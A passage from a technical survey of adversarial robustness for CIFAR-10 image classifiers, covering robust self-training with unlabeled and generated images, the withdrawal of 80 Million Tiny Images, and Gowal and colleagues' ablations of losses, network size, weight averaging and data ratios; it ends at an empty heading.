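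Ordinary training was much more sensitive, losing about 0.78 points of clean accuracy for each additional percentage point of classifier error. Uesato and colleagues' explanation is that the network mainly learns from unlabeled images to keep its predictions stable, and it can still learn this from a mislabeled image.

In *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) came to a different conclusion. They also kept 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, but varied both the number of unlabeled images and the share of those images given correct labels. Clean and robust accuracy both improved significantly as the labels became more accurate, and inaccurate labels did more harm when there were more unlabeled images. An ordinary classifier trained on the 4,000 labels correctly labeled only about 73% of the other images.

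One way to get better labels is to train two networks together. Both learn from the labeled images, and another loss term makes their predictions agree on the unlabeled ones, so that each can correct the other's mistakes. Identical networks couldn't correct each other, so each also trains on adversarial examples computed against the other, which keeps the two different. This method labeled between 80% and 90% of the unlabeled CIFAR-10 images correctly, and adversarial training on its labels gave better clean and robust accuracy than robust self-training.

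The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An error rate of 27% is just above the range in which Uesato and colleagues saw little effect. Zhang, Han and colleagues also gave the stability penalty in TRADES a weight of 1, where Carmon and colleagues used 6, so the labels had more influence on training. They tested small networks against PGD attacks of at most 20 steps, and the size of their improvement may differ with stronger attacks or larger networks. Pseudo-label quality is probably a real limit when there are only a few thousand labels. It matters less with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, because a first classifier trained on them is much more accurate.

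### Irrelevant images

In the Gaussian model, irrelevant points add noise but no signal. Carmon and colleagues tested whether the same is true of photographs by replacing part of their 500,000 images with random ones from the same collection. They used a much narrower network, a WRN-40-2, which reached 52.1% robust accuracy without unlabeled images.

The improvement grew steadily with the share of unlabeled images that were relevant. Using only random images barely helped adversarial training but did not hurt it. The gain was noticeable when half of the images were relevant, and close to the full gain at 80%. Certified accuracy was more sensitive, and fell below its level without unlabeled images when 20% or fewer were relevant. Moderate filtering therefore seems enough for adversarial training.

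Uesato and colleagues also tried replacing the unlabeled CIFAR-10 images with images from a filtered part of 80 Million Tiny Images, again using 4,000 labels and 32,000 unlabeled images. Robust accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 54.1% for unlabeled CIFAR-10 images and about 32% without any unlabeled images. Even CIFAR-10's unlabeled images had been selected by people, who rejected drawings and pictures with several objects. The replacement images from 80 Million Tiny Images still gave about three quarters of the benefit.

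They then combined all of CIFAR-10 with larger sets of web images. The table's last column shows accuracy under MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn, using 200 steps and 20 restarts per class.

| Extra images | Network depth | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 34 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 34 | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
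| 200,000 | 34 | 85.9% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 34 | 78.3% | 58.0% | 49.0% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 86.8% | 62.9% | 55.0% |
| 200,000 | 106 | 86.5% | 63.7% | 56.3% |

With a network of depth 34, training on the 200,000 images improved on TRADES by five points under the 20-step attack but by less than one point under MultiTargeted. Most of the final improvement came from deeper networks. Uesato and colleagues noticed that with this much data, robust accuracy was low even on the training images, a sign that the network was too small for the dataset.

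Every measure was worse with 500,000 images than with 200,000. Uesato and colleagues attributed this to a larger share of irrelevant images. Their filter first kept images whose keyword named a kind of animal or vehicle in one of the ten classes. About two million images passed, but half were dogs, and very few were deer or frogs. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier then ranked the images in each class by confidence. A larger set has to include images with lower confidence. Some classes also had fewer than 50,000 images, so the 500,000-image set contains duplicates.

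*C-Score* (2026), a paper on semi-supervised learning in general, warns that a model's confidence can become an unreliable guide to label quality when the unlabeled data come from a different distribution. For example, the images wrongly labeled as frogs and deer in Carmon and colleagues' set were among those the classifier had ranked as most certain.

Carmon and colleagues' own 500,000 images helped, so that number is not too large in itself. The two groups also used different training methods, so the images may not explain the whole difference. Gowal and colleagues later addressed this question by comparing four unlabeled sets.

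Uesato and colleagues also found that leaked test images can inflate results. At first, they removed only exact copies of CIFAR-10 test images from the web images. Removing near-copies as well lowered robust accuracy by roughly 0.5 to 2 points.

### Diminishing returns

Carmon and colleagues trained on random subsets of their 500,000 images to see how the benefit depends on quantity. About 100,000 images gave half of the full gain. If the full gain is seven points, the remaining 400,000 images added about 3.5 points, or about 1.5 points for each doubling.

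If this trend held, another seven points would take a very large number of images. Carmon and colleagues advised against relying on it because they used the same adversarial training settings for every subset. The network trained with 40,000 unlabeled images scored lower than the one trained without unlabeled images, probably because the settings did not suit such a small set. They also expected the point of diminishing returns to move as networks and computing budgets grew. They could not test larger sets from the same source because 80 Million Tiny Images contains few relevant images beyond the first 500,000.

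### Virtual adversarial training and augmentation

Unlabeled images help much less if they aren't assigned fixed labels for training. Carmon and colleagues adapted virtual adversarial training, which applies only the stability penalty to unlabeled images, using the same 500,000 images and a full multi-step attack. The WRN-28-10 reached 56.5% robust accuracy, about one point above TRADES and six points below robust self-training. On the smaller WRN-40-2, adding a term that rewards confident predictions on unlabeled images lowered robust accuracy from 53.6% to as low as 15.4%, depending on the term's weight.

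Carmon and colleagues suggested this was because the pseudo-labels were accurate enough to provide a useful signal, and because a robust network never becomes accurate enough on clean images to supply equally good targets itself. Uesato and colleagues found a similar pattern with 4,000 labels. Their online targets, which also rely on the network's current predictions, improved robust accuracy by 12.9 points, but fixed pseudo-labels did significantly better on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabeled images.

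Augmentation enlarges a training set without collecting more images. Carmon and colleagues tried cutout and AutoAugment, which applies combinations of image transformations found by an automated search. With only the usual crops and flips, their network overfit and ended training at 47.5% robust accuracy. Cutout raised this to 51.2%, and AutoAugment left it nearly unchanged at 47.4%. Early stopping did better than either, at 54.1%.

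In ordinary training, by contrast, augmentation helped more than unlabeled images. Self-training on the 500,000 images raised clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with about 1.4 points for AutoAugment on the same architecture. This supports the view that the shortage of images is specific to robust classification.

### Selecting images near the decision boundary

Carmon and colleagues chose the images that their classifier was most certain about. More recent work selects, from among those images, the ones a classifier is less certain about. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) reasoned that images near the decision boundary contribute more to a network's robustness, because a small perturbation can change their predicted class.

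Their best method passes every unlabeled image through an ordinary classifier and records the activations just before its final layer. The k-means clustering algorithm then divides these activations into groups, each with a centre. An image that is almost equally far from its two nearest centres probably lies near a boundary. The method mixes such images with others from further away, because a network trained only on boundary images can overfit to them.

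The table shows their results for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. An epoch here means 50,000 training images, whatever the size of the dataset.

| Unlabeled images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 49.2% |
| 100,000, random | 87.1% | 54.2% |
| 100,000, selected | 88.7% | 57.8% |
| All 500,000, stopped after 100 epochs | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| All 500,000, about 200 epochs | 89.7% | 58.6% |

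The random subset gave about half of the full gain, which confirms Carmon and colleagues' estimate under a stronger attack. The selected subset gave about 90%. Choosing better images, without adding more, can therefore recover more than half of the gain that a random subset misses.

The saving in computation is less clear. Accuracy with the selected images peaked at about 100 epochs, and training took 15 hours instead of 28. But training on all 500,000 images for the same 100 epochs gave nearly the same accuracy, 57.6%, so for these real images, selection mainly reduces the number of images needed. With a million images from a diffusion model, accuracy was 1.3 points higher with the selected fifth than with the full set after the same amount of training.

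### The objection about the source

A classifier trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels selected the 500,000 unlabeled images, even for the test where robust self-training itself received only 8,000 or 2,000 labels. The experiments with these images therefore relied on labels more than they appear to. The selected images also come from the same collection as CIFAR-10, so they probably resemble its test images more closely than most web images do.

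Carmon and colleagues acknowledged the first problem but replied that the classifier only imitates a setting where most unlabeled images are already relevant. Since a set with 80% relevant images worked almost as well as the full selection, a weaker classifier trained on fewer labels should make little difference. The argument is reasonable, though they did not run the experiment. The SVHN results and Uesato and colleagues' test with unlabeled CIFAR-10 images also support it, because neither used a classifier to select images.

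These replies do not address the fact that, in all of these experiments, the unlabeled images come from the labeled dataset itself or from the collection behind it. Ghosh and colleagues did test separate sources on the task of recognising COVID-19, with 852 labeled chest X-rays and 5,910 unlabeled ones from another collection. Robust accuracy was 58% with all the unlabeled images and 57% with a selected fifth, but the labeled set has two equally common classes, so guessing would give 50%. These results are weak evidence that unlabeled images from another source help as much as they do on CIFAR-10.

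### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

In 2020, the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images at MIT and New York University took the collection offline. Lero, an Irish research centre, credits the decision to work by its doctoral researcher Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu of the company UnifyID, who had found thousands of images labeled with racist and misogynistic insults. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 images were labeled with the same racial slur, and the collection included sexual photographs taken without consent.

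The creators said in a statement reproduced by The Next Web (2020) that they had collected the images automatically, using nouns from the lexical database WordNet as search terms. They considered the collection too large, and the images too small, to check reliably by hand. They apologised and asked researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies.

Carmon and colleagues ignored the keywords when choosing their images, so the offensive labels did not enter their training. But their 500,000 images come from the withdrawn collection, so the request arguably covers them too. Some researchers have continued to use them, including Ghosh and colleagues in 2025. Images from a generative model trained only on CIFAR-10 avoid the problem.

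## What Gowal et al. found by varying each ingredient

Papers on adversarial training often change one part of the method and take the other settings from earlier work, which makes it hard to tell how much each part contributes. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 150 robust networks, changing one choice at a time and then combining the best ones. Few of the changes raised accuracy by more than a point or two on their own, but the best network classified 65.88% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack, 6.35 points above the previous record.

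### The baseline and the evaluation

The baseline applies plain adversarial training to a WRN-28-10 with 36 million parameters, using ten-step PGD attacks with a bound of 8/255. Without unlabeled images, training lasts 200 epochs with batches of 128. With them, it lasts 19,500 steps, and each batch contains 512 CIFAR-10 images and 512 from Carmon and colleagues' pseudo-labeled set of 500,000. Those steps use each labeled image about 200 times and each unlabeled one about 20 times.

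Gowal and colleagues trained two networks for each setting, with early stopping based on 1,024 held-out images, and kept the one that did better on those images. They attacked it on the full test set with the two versions of APGD from AutoAttack and with MultiTargeted, using up to 200 steps and 10 restarts. Carmon and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of 59.47% under this test and 59.53% under AutoAttack, so the two tests are nearly interchangeable.

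They trained the baseline ten times. Robust accuracy was 50.80 ± 0.23% without unlabeled images and 58.41 ± 0.25% with them. If these ranges are standard deviations, chance alone typically separates two results by about 0.35 points, so a difference of less than about 0.7 points, like many of those below, is weak evidence that one setting is better.

The unlabeled images added 7.6 points, far more than any other change to the baseline.

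### Training losses and gradient masking

The table compares plain adversarial training with TRADES and with MART, a loss from 2020. Like TRADES, MART penalises predictions that change within the norm ball, but it multiplies the penalty by one minus the probability of the correct class on the clean image. The multiplier is 0.1 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and rises to 0.7 when that probability is 0.3. Training therefore concentrates on images where the network gives the correct class a low probability.

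| Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, with unlabeled images | Robust accuracy, with unlabeled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| MART | 80.51% | 51.93% | 90.45% | 58.25% |

TRADES raised robust accuracy by about one point in both settings but lowered clean accuracy by more than two. This contradicts Rice and colleagues, who found that plain training with early stopping did at least as well as TRADES.

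Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, probably explains much of the disagreement. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the settings of 21 published methods and found weight decay values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005. The public TRADES code used 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for plain training. When Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with each method's original value, plain training reached 52.19% accuracy under AutoAttack and TRADES reached 51.54%. With 0.0005 for both, TRADES reached 53.80%, compared with 52.19% for plain training.

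MART did as well as TRADES without unlabeled images. When unlabeled images were added, it did slightly worse than plain adversarial training. MART also tends to mask gradients from weak attacks. A WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained with MART and unlabeled images had 71.08% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack and 60.63% under their full set of attacks. It would have looked like the best network in the study if they had used only the PGD attack.

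Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, obtained a similar result with a WRN-34-10. MART had higher robust accuracy than TRADES under 20-step PGD (58.56% vs. 56.33%) but lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack (51.10% vs. 53.08%).

The attack used in training can also cause masking. It usually maximises the same loss that the network minimises, but Gowal and colleagues tried other combinations, including an attack on the margin loss, the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one. Plain training against this attack gave 54.72% accuracy under a 40-step attack that also used the margin loss, slightly above the baseline's 53.87%. Under the full set of attacks, accuracy was only 48.79%, two points below the baseline. With unlabeled images, accuracy dropped 6.35 points between the two tests.

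The best combination depended on whether unlabeled images were used. Without them, TRADES did best with a cross-entropy attack, at 52.76%. With them, it did best with its usual attack on the KL divergence, at 59.45%. In both settings, the lead over the alternative was less than a percentage point.

### The strength of the training attack

A stronger attack during training generally gave a more robust network, with diminishing returns:

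| Attack steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, with unlabeled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 58.87% |

Going from 10 steps to 16 added about half a point in each setting, barely more than the variation between runs. Each parameter update then needs 17 gradient computations instead of 11, so training takes about 55% more computation. The gain is too small to justify this, and later work has mostly stayed with 10 steps.

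The training attack can also use a larger bound than the test attack. With a training bound of 9.6/255, plain training reached 51.81% against the usual 8/255 test attack, almost the same as TRADES. When unlabeled images were added, the larger bound improved plain training by only 0.36 points. TRADES gained 0.9 points at 8.8/255 without unlabeled images, but lost 0.8 points at 9.6/255 with them. Gowal and colleagues suggest that TRADES benefits less consistently because it already controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy, which a larger bound also changes.

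### Depth and width

Gowal and colleagues trained twelve sizes of WideResNet. The table gives half of them.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, with unlabeled images | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy, with unlabeled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 50.80% | 58.41% | 84.85% | 90.93% |
| WRN-28-20 | 51.78% | 59.90% | 86.87% | 91.63% |
| WRN-34-20 | 52.91% | 60.90% | 87.32% | 92.14% |
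| WRN-46-10 | 52.02% | 59.40% | 85.98% | 91.71% |
| WRN-46-15 | 52.74% | 60.56% | 86.73% | 91.78% |
| WRN-46-20 | 53.24% | 61.14% | 87.22% | 92.08% |

The largest of these networks has about seven times as many parameters as the smallest. Its robust accuracy was 2.4 points higher without unlabeled images and 2.7 points higher with them. Its clean accuracy was also higher, whereas TRADES gains robustness at the expense of clean accuracy.

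Making the network deeper improved robustness more than making it wider. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 have roughly the same number of parameters, and both took about five hours to train, but the deeper WRN-46-15 was 0.96 points more robust without unlabeled images and 0.66 points more robust with them.

The gains from size were small among the largest networks. WRN-46-20 has about 40% more parameters than WRN-34-20 but was only 0.33 and 0.24 points more robust, which could be chance. A sevenfold increase in size gave only about a third as much improvement as the unlabeled images. This fits Prach and Lampert's view that network size is not the main bottleneck on CIFAR-10, although it does matter.

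### Weight averaging and flat minima

Weight averaging keeps a second copy $\theta'$ of the network's parameters $\theta$ and updates it after every training step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With a decay rate $\tau$ of 0.995, the copy is roughly an average over the last 200 steps. Training proceeds as usual, and only evaluation uses the averaged copy, so the method adds very little overhead.

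Gowal and colleagues report that averaging model weights raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points without unlabeled images and by 0.73 points with them. The 1.41-point gain is larger than the gain from TRADES. The best decay rate depended on whether unlabeled images were used. A rate of 0.999 gave the 1.41-point gain without them but lowered robust accuracy by 1.25 points with them. Averaging also made early stopping easier. The averaged network stayed near its best robust accuracy for about 25 epochs, while the ordinary one peaked shortly after a cut in the learning rate and then declined.

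Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) independently found the benefit of weight averaging at about the same time, in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*. They combined it with knowledge distillation from already trained networks, which improved robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points across five datasets and several training methods. Because these gains come from both techniques, the DeepMind experiment is the clearer test of averaging alone.

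One explanation is that averaging finds a flatter minimum, a point where the training loss rises only slowly as the parameters change. Wu and colleagues tried to produce flat minima directly, by attacking the parameters as well as the images. If $\rho(w)$ is the adversarial loss at parameters $w$, their method solves

$$\min_w \max_{v} \rho(w+v), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\|w_l\| \text{ for every layer } l$$

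Each training step has three parts:

1. PGD finds the perturbed images as usual.
2. A single gradient step moves the parameters in the direction that most increases the loss over the whole batch. On WideResNets, the change in each layer is at most 0.5% of the size of that layer's parameters.
3. The method computes the gradient at these worsened parameters and uses it to update the original ones.

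This adds about 8% to training time. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Robust self-training used a WRN-28-10, and the others used a WRN-34-10.

| Training method | Without weight perturbation | With weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART | 51.10% | 54.23% |
| Robust self-training | 59.53% | 60.05% |

Random parameter changes of the same size had almost no effect on the loss or on robustness, so the direction of the change matters. The method also nearly removed robust overfitting. A small residual network ended training at 54.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 44.4% for plain training.

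However, a flat minimum does not guarantee high test accuracy. Among the methods that Wu and colleagues compared, early stopping gave the flattest minimum and the smallest gap between training and test accuracy, but not the highest test accuracy. Training had stopped when the network classified only about 60% of its training images correctly under attack, so test accuracy was limited despite the small gap.

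Weight averaging and weight perturbation both helped less when training included unlabeled images. The gain from averaging fell by half, and weight perturbation added 3.1 points to TRADES but only 0.5 to robust self-training, which uses the TRADES loss with unlabeled images. These techniques and additional images may therefore partly solve the same problem, overfitting. The gain from larger networks did not shrink with unlabeled images.

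Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that adding 500,000 pseudo-labeled images eliminated robust overfitting, yet averaging the network's parameters still improved robust accuracy. Without those images, even the averaged network eventually overfitted, because the average gives less and less weight to the earlier, better parameters.

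### Activation functions and augmentation

An activation function transforms the output of each unit in a network. The usual choice, ReLU, has a sharp corner at zero. SiLU, also called Swish, is a smooth alternative defined as $x/(1+e^{-x})$. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised robust accuracy by 0.60 points without unlabeled images and 1.13 points with them.

Earlier work on ImageNet had found that smooth functions in general improved robustness, and researchers thought this was because these functions gave the attack and the training more useful gradients. Smoothness was not enough on CIFAR-10, where softplus, which is also smooth, scored slightly below ReLU without unlabeled images and 0.6 points below it with them. Pang and colleagues found that softplus helped a ResNet-18 more than wider networks, and concluded that smooth functions are most useful when a network is too small for adversarial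 training.

Three popular augmentation methods reduced robust accuracy:

| Augmentation | Change in robust accuracy | Change with unlabeled images |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | −0.43 | −1.84 |
| RandAugment | −3.43 | −5.93 |
| AugMix | −0.68 | −1.79 |
| Random conversion to greyscale | +0.69 | +0.29 |

Gowal and colleagues noted that the first three were mainly tuned for ImageNet and might do better with other settings. They still concluded, much as Rice and colleagues had, that augmentation that works for ordinary training does not necessarily improve robustness.

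Rebuffi and colleagues overturned this conclusion within months by combining weight averaging with CutMix, an augmentation that replaces part of one image with part of another. Without averaging, the best robust accuracy with CutMix was about the same as with ordinary cropping, but it did not decline late in training, so averaging could combine many equally good versions of the network. With both techniques and no extra images, robust accuracy reached 60.07%, compared with 57.14% for Gowal and colleagues' best network trained without extra images.

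The reversal shows that changing one ingredient at a time can miss a change that does nothing alone but helps when combined with another.

### Training length, batch size and weight decay

Longer training helped only up to a point, even with early stopping. Epochs in the table count 50,000 images each, labeled or unlabeled.

| Training epochs | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, with unlabeled images |
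|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.25% | not tested |
| 100 | 49.89% | 53.20% |
| 200 | 50.80% | 57.37% |
| 400 | 50.16% | 58.41% |
| 800 | not tested | 56.98% |

The best training length doubled when the network had more images to learn from, so a result about training length holds only for the amount of data used.

The best learning-rate schedule also depended on other choices. On the baseline without unlabeled images, cutting the rate in two steps was 3.3 points better than lowering it smoothly along a cosine curve. With unlabeled images, weight averaging and a WRN-70-16, the cosine schedule was 0.24 points better.

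Without unlabeled images, raising the batch size from the baseline's 128 to 512 improved robust accuracy by 0.88 points. Neither 256 nor 1,024 gave any gain, so some of this improvement may be luck. With unlabeled images, robust accuracy rose steadily with batch size, from 56.71% at 128 to 58.41% at 1,024.

Training without weight decay reduced robust accuracy by about five points, both with and without unlabeled images. Without unlabeled images, robust accuracy stayed between 50.4% and 50.8% for weight decay values from 0.0001 to 0.001. With unlabeled images, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 added one point. Pang and colleagues found a much larger effect: the same increase raised their WRN-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%.

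The reason for this difference is unclear. Pang and colleagues observed that networks with less weight decay overfit sooner, but a weight decay of 0.0005 remained best even when they cut the learning rate before overfitting began. The two studies used different networks and training schedules, and neither group tested whether this explains the disagreement. Both studies support 0.0005 as a safe choice.

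Pang and colleagues also examined several settings that the DeepMind study left alone:

- The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, mattered a great deal. On a ResNet-18, the Adam optimizer gave 44.04% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.51% for ordinary stochastic gradient descent with momentum.
- Batch normalization rescales a network's internal values, using either the statistics of the current batch or running averages. Using the running averages while computing the training attacks raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points under AutoAttack.
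- Ending the attack early on some training images raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy by three to four points but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack by about two. Under ten-step PGD, the loss was at most one point, so a weak test would have made the change look nearly free.

Gowal and colleagues disagreed with Pang and colleagues about label smoothing, which replaces a target probability of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower value. Pang and colleagues measured gains of 0.5 to 1 point with moderate smoothing. Gowal and colleagues found no clear pattern on labeled images, and on unlabeled images every amount they tried lowered robust accuracy slightly. Gains this small are hard to separate from variation between runs.

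### The amount and weight of unlabeled images

Uesato and colleagues had found that 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images gave worse results than 200,000. To study the effect of quantity, Gowal and colleagues repeated Carmon and colleagues' selection method with a different classifier and made sets of three sizes. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, plus images the classifier was less certain about. They trained a WRN-28-10 on each set with plain adversarial training.

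| Unlabeled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000, Carmon and colleagues' selection | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| 200,000, new selection | 90.95% | 57.29% |
| 500,000, new selection | 90.68% | 59.12% |
| 1 million, new selection | 91.00% | 58.89% |

Increasing the number of images from 200,000 to 500,000 added 1.83 points. Quantity alone therefore did not cause the loss that Uesato and colleagues saw over the same range. Their filter and duplicate images are a more likely cause.

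The new selection of 500,000 images was also 0.71 points better than the original one, although the selection method differed only in the classifier. Choosing slightly better images may have mattered about as much as some changes to the training method.

Robust accuracy was 0.23 points lower with a million images than with 500,000, but this drop is no larger than the variation between runs of the same setting, so it is not evidence of a decline. Gowal and colleagues interpret it as a sign of a sweet spot, beyond which additional images are too irrelevant to help. That is plausible, since Carmon and colleagues also thought the collection contained few relevant images beyond the first 500,000.

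Half of every batch came from the unlabeled set, whatever its size, so the comparison also changed how often the network trained on each unlabeled image. Under the standard schedule, that was about 20 times with 500,000 images and about 10 times with a million. Each image in the larger set also had half as much weight relative to a labeled one. If the larger set needed longer training or more weight, this comparison would understate its value.

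Another experiment supports this objection. Gowal and colleagues varied the share of labeled and unlabeled images in each batch, using Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 images:

| Labeled to unlabeled | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9:1 | 51.79% |
| 7:3 | 56.58% |
| 5:5 | 58.41% |
| 4:6 | 59.04% |
| 3:7 | 59.36% |
| 2:8 | 59.13% |
| 1:9 | 58.06% |

The best ratio was 3:7, which scored 0.95 points higher than 5:5. On the million-image set, 3:7 was again best and added 1.32 points. Added to 58.89%, that makes about 60.2%, the highest figure for any of these sets with a WRN-28-10 and plain training. Gowal et al. noted that larger sets might allow larger gains.

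Gowal et al. did not report results for the new set of 500,000 at a 3:7 ratio. If it gained the same 0.95 points as the original set, it would reach about 60.1%, practically the same as the set of one million. At most, we can conclude that doubling the set from 500,000 to a million made little difference with this network and schedule.

### The combined recipe

The final networks combined TRADES, SiLU, weight averaging at 0.995 and a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters. Gowal and colleagues also used the 3:7 ratio and the cosine schedule when training with unlabeled images, and batches of 512 when training without them. They tuned these choices on CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_\infty$ norm and kept the same settings for the other tests in the table. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at the standard bounds.

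| Dataset and norm | Unlabeled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | no | 85.29% | 57.20% | 53.74% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | yes | 91.10% | 65.88% | 59.53% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | no | 90.90% | 74.50% | 69.24% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | yes | 94.74% | 80.53% | 72.91% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | no | 60.86% | 30.03% | 18.95% |
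| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | yes | 69.15% | 36.88% | 28.42% |

The 36.88% in the paper's abstract is a CIFAR-100 result, misprinted as CIFAR-10. The paper's results and RobustBench both list it under CIFAR-100, where the network still ranked seventh in April 2026.

The recipe also worked on a second norm and a second dataset without new tuning, which is good evidence that the gains are not specific to one benchmark. On SVHN, a WRN-28-10 trained with the recipe reached 56.83% without extra images, compared with 50.08% for the same architecture trained with plain adversarial training and early stopping.

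About half of the 6.35-point improvement over Carmon and colleagues' record came from the larger network, and half from the other changes. The record of 59.53% used a WRN-28-10. With the new recipe, a network of the same size reached 62.80%, a gain of 3.27 points. Moving to the WRN-70-16 added another 3.08.

At equal network size, the gains measured separately add up to almost the same improvement as all the changes combined. The baseline network, trained using TRADES and the images from Carmon et al., reached 59.45%. Weight averaging added 0.73 points, SiLU 1.13, the 3:7 ratio 0.95 and the new selection of images 0.71. Together with the baseline, these gains total 62.97%, and the combined network reached 62.80%. Each estimate has an error of a few tenths of a point, so the close agreement is partly luck, but the gains clearly did not cancel one another out.

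Pang and colleagues gained less from combining changes. Softplus and label smoothing together added 0.8 points on a WRN-34-10 but only 0.4 on a WRN-34-20. Their best result without extra images, 54.39% with TRADES on a WRN-34-20, was 2.47 points below the 56.86% that Gowal and colleagues reached with the same architecture.

Wu and colleagues came closer to the 57.20% that Gowal and colleagues reached with a WRN-70-16. They reached 56.17%, also without extra images, using a WRN-34-10, which has about a sixth as many parameters. Gowal and colleagues expected weight perturbation to improve their recipe further, but suspected that weight averaging already had a similar effect.

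The best network reached 65.88%, about 15 points above the plain baseline without unlabeled images, which reached 50.80%. The unlabeled images account for about half of this gain. They added 7.6 points to the baseline and 8.7 points to the full recipe with the WRN-70-16, so better training and larger networks did not reduce the benefit of the unlabeled images.

### Whether the study found a limit

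Gowal et al. tested how far existing adversarial training techniques could go and found small improvements that added up, but no limit, despite the paper's title. The largest networks and strongest training attacks they tested generally gave the best results. Robust accuracy was rising slowly at the top of both ranges, but the differences there were too small to distinguish slow growth from a plateau.

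When Gowal et al. found a best value, such as 400 epochs of training or 500,000 unlabeled images, it was best only for one combination of the other settings. The later success of augmentation with weight averaging shows how easily such a result can change. To estimate a true ceiling, researchers have to vary network size, data and training length together over a much wider range, as Bartoldson and colleagues did in 2024 when they predicted a plateau near 90%.

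Later record holders kept most of the recipe. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a WRN-70-16 with SiLU, TRADES, weight averaging at 0.995 and a weight decay of 0.0005. It kept the 3:7 ratio for sets of a million extra images but used 2:8 for larger sets. Bartoldson and colleagues adopted nearly the same settings, including ten attack steps. Both groups replaced the web images with many more generated ones. Wang and colleagues trained their best network for 2,000 epochs, five times the number that had worked best with 500,000 web images.

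## Training on generated images

Robust self-training needs many unlabeled images that resemble the labeled ones. For CIFAR-10, researchers took them from 80 Million Tiny Images until its creators withdrew the collection. Since 2021, most of the best results have come from images produced by a generator, a network that makes new images resembling its training images. Researchers usually train the generator only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so the method needs no outside data.

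### The procedure

The method adapts robust self-training in four steps:

1. Train a generator and an ordinary classifier on the original training set.
2. Draw many images from the generator and label them. A class-conditional generator takes a class as its input, and that class becomes the label. For other generators, the ordinary classifier assigns a pseudo-label.
3. Filter the images if necessary. Wang and colleagues generated five million images and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. They did not filter larger sets.
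4. Train a new classifier adversarially on real and generated images together.

Each batch contains a fixed share of real images. At 30%, an epoch of 50,000 images contains 15,000 real images and 35,000 generated ones. An epoch therefore takes the same amount of time no matter how many images the generator has produced.

### Augmentation and its limits

Augmentation is a simpler way to make new images from old ones, but one such method, CutMix, improves robustness only when combined with weight averaging. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compares the averaged network to an ensemble, which works best when its members are equally accurate but make different mistakes.

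Without averaging, mixup's robust accuracy peaked lower than that of ordinary cropping but did not decline late in training. Averaging helped here too, lifting mixup's accuracy above cropping's. CutMix did better still, raising the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.4% to 57.5%.

Augmentation is less useful when there are already many extra images. With the 500,000 web images, CutMix lowered a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by one point and raised a WRN-70-16's by 0.7 points. Wang and colleagues later tried five augmentation methods with a million generated images, and none improved on ordinary cropping and flipping.

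One reason may be that augmented images stay too close to the originals. For each of 10,000 CutMix images, Rebuffi and colleagues found the most similar image among the training images, the test images and the other CutMix images. The closest was a training image in 84% of cases and a test image in 4%. For the web images, the shares were 30% and 29%, so the closest match was about as likely to be an unseen test image as a training image.

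### Comparing generators

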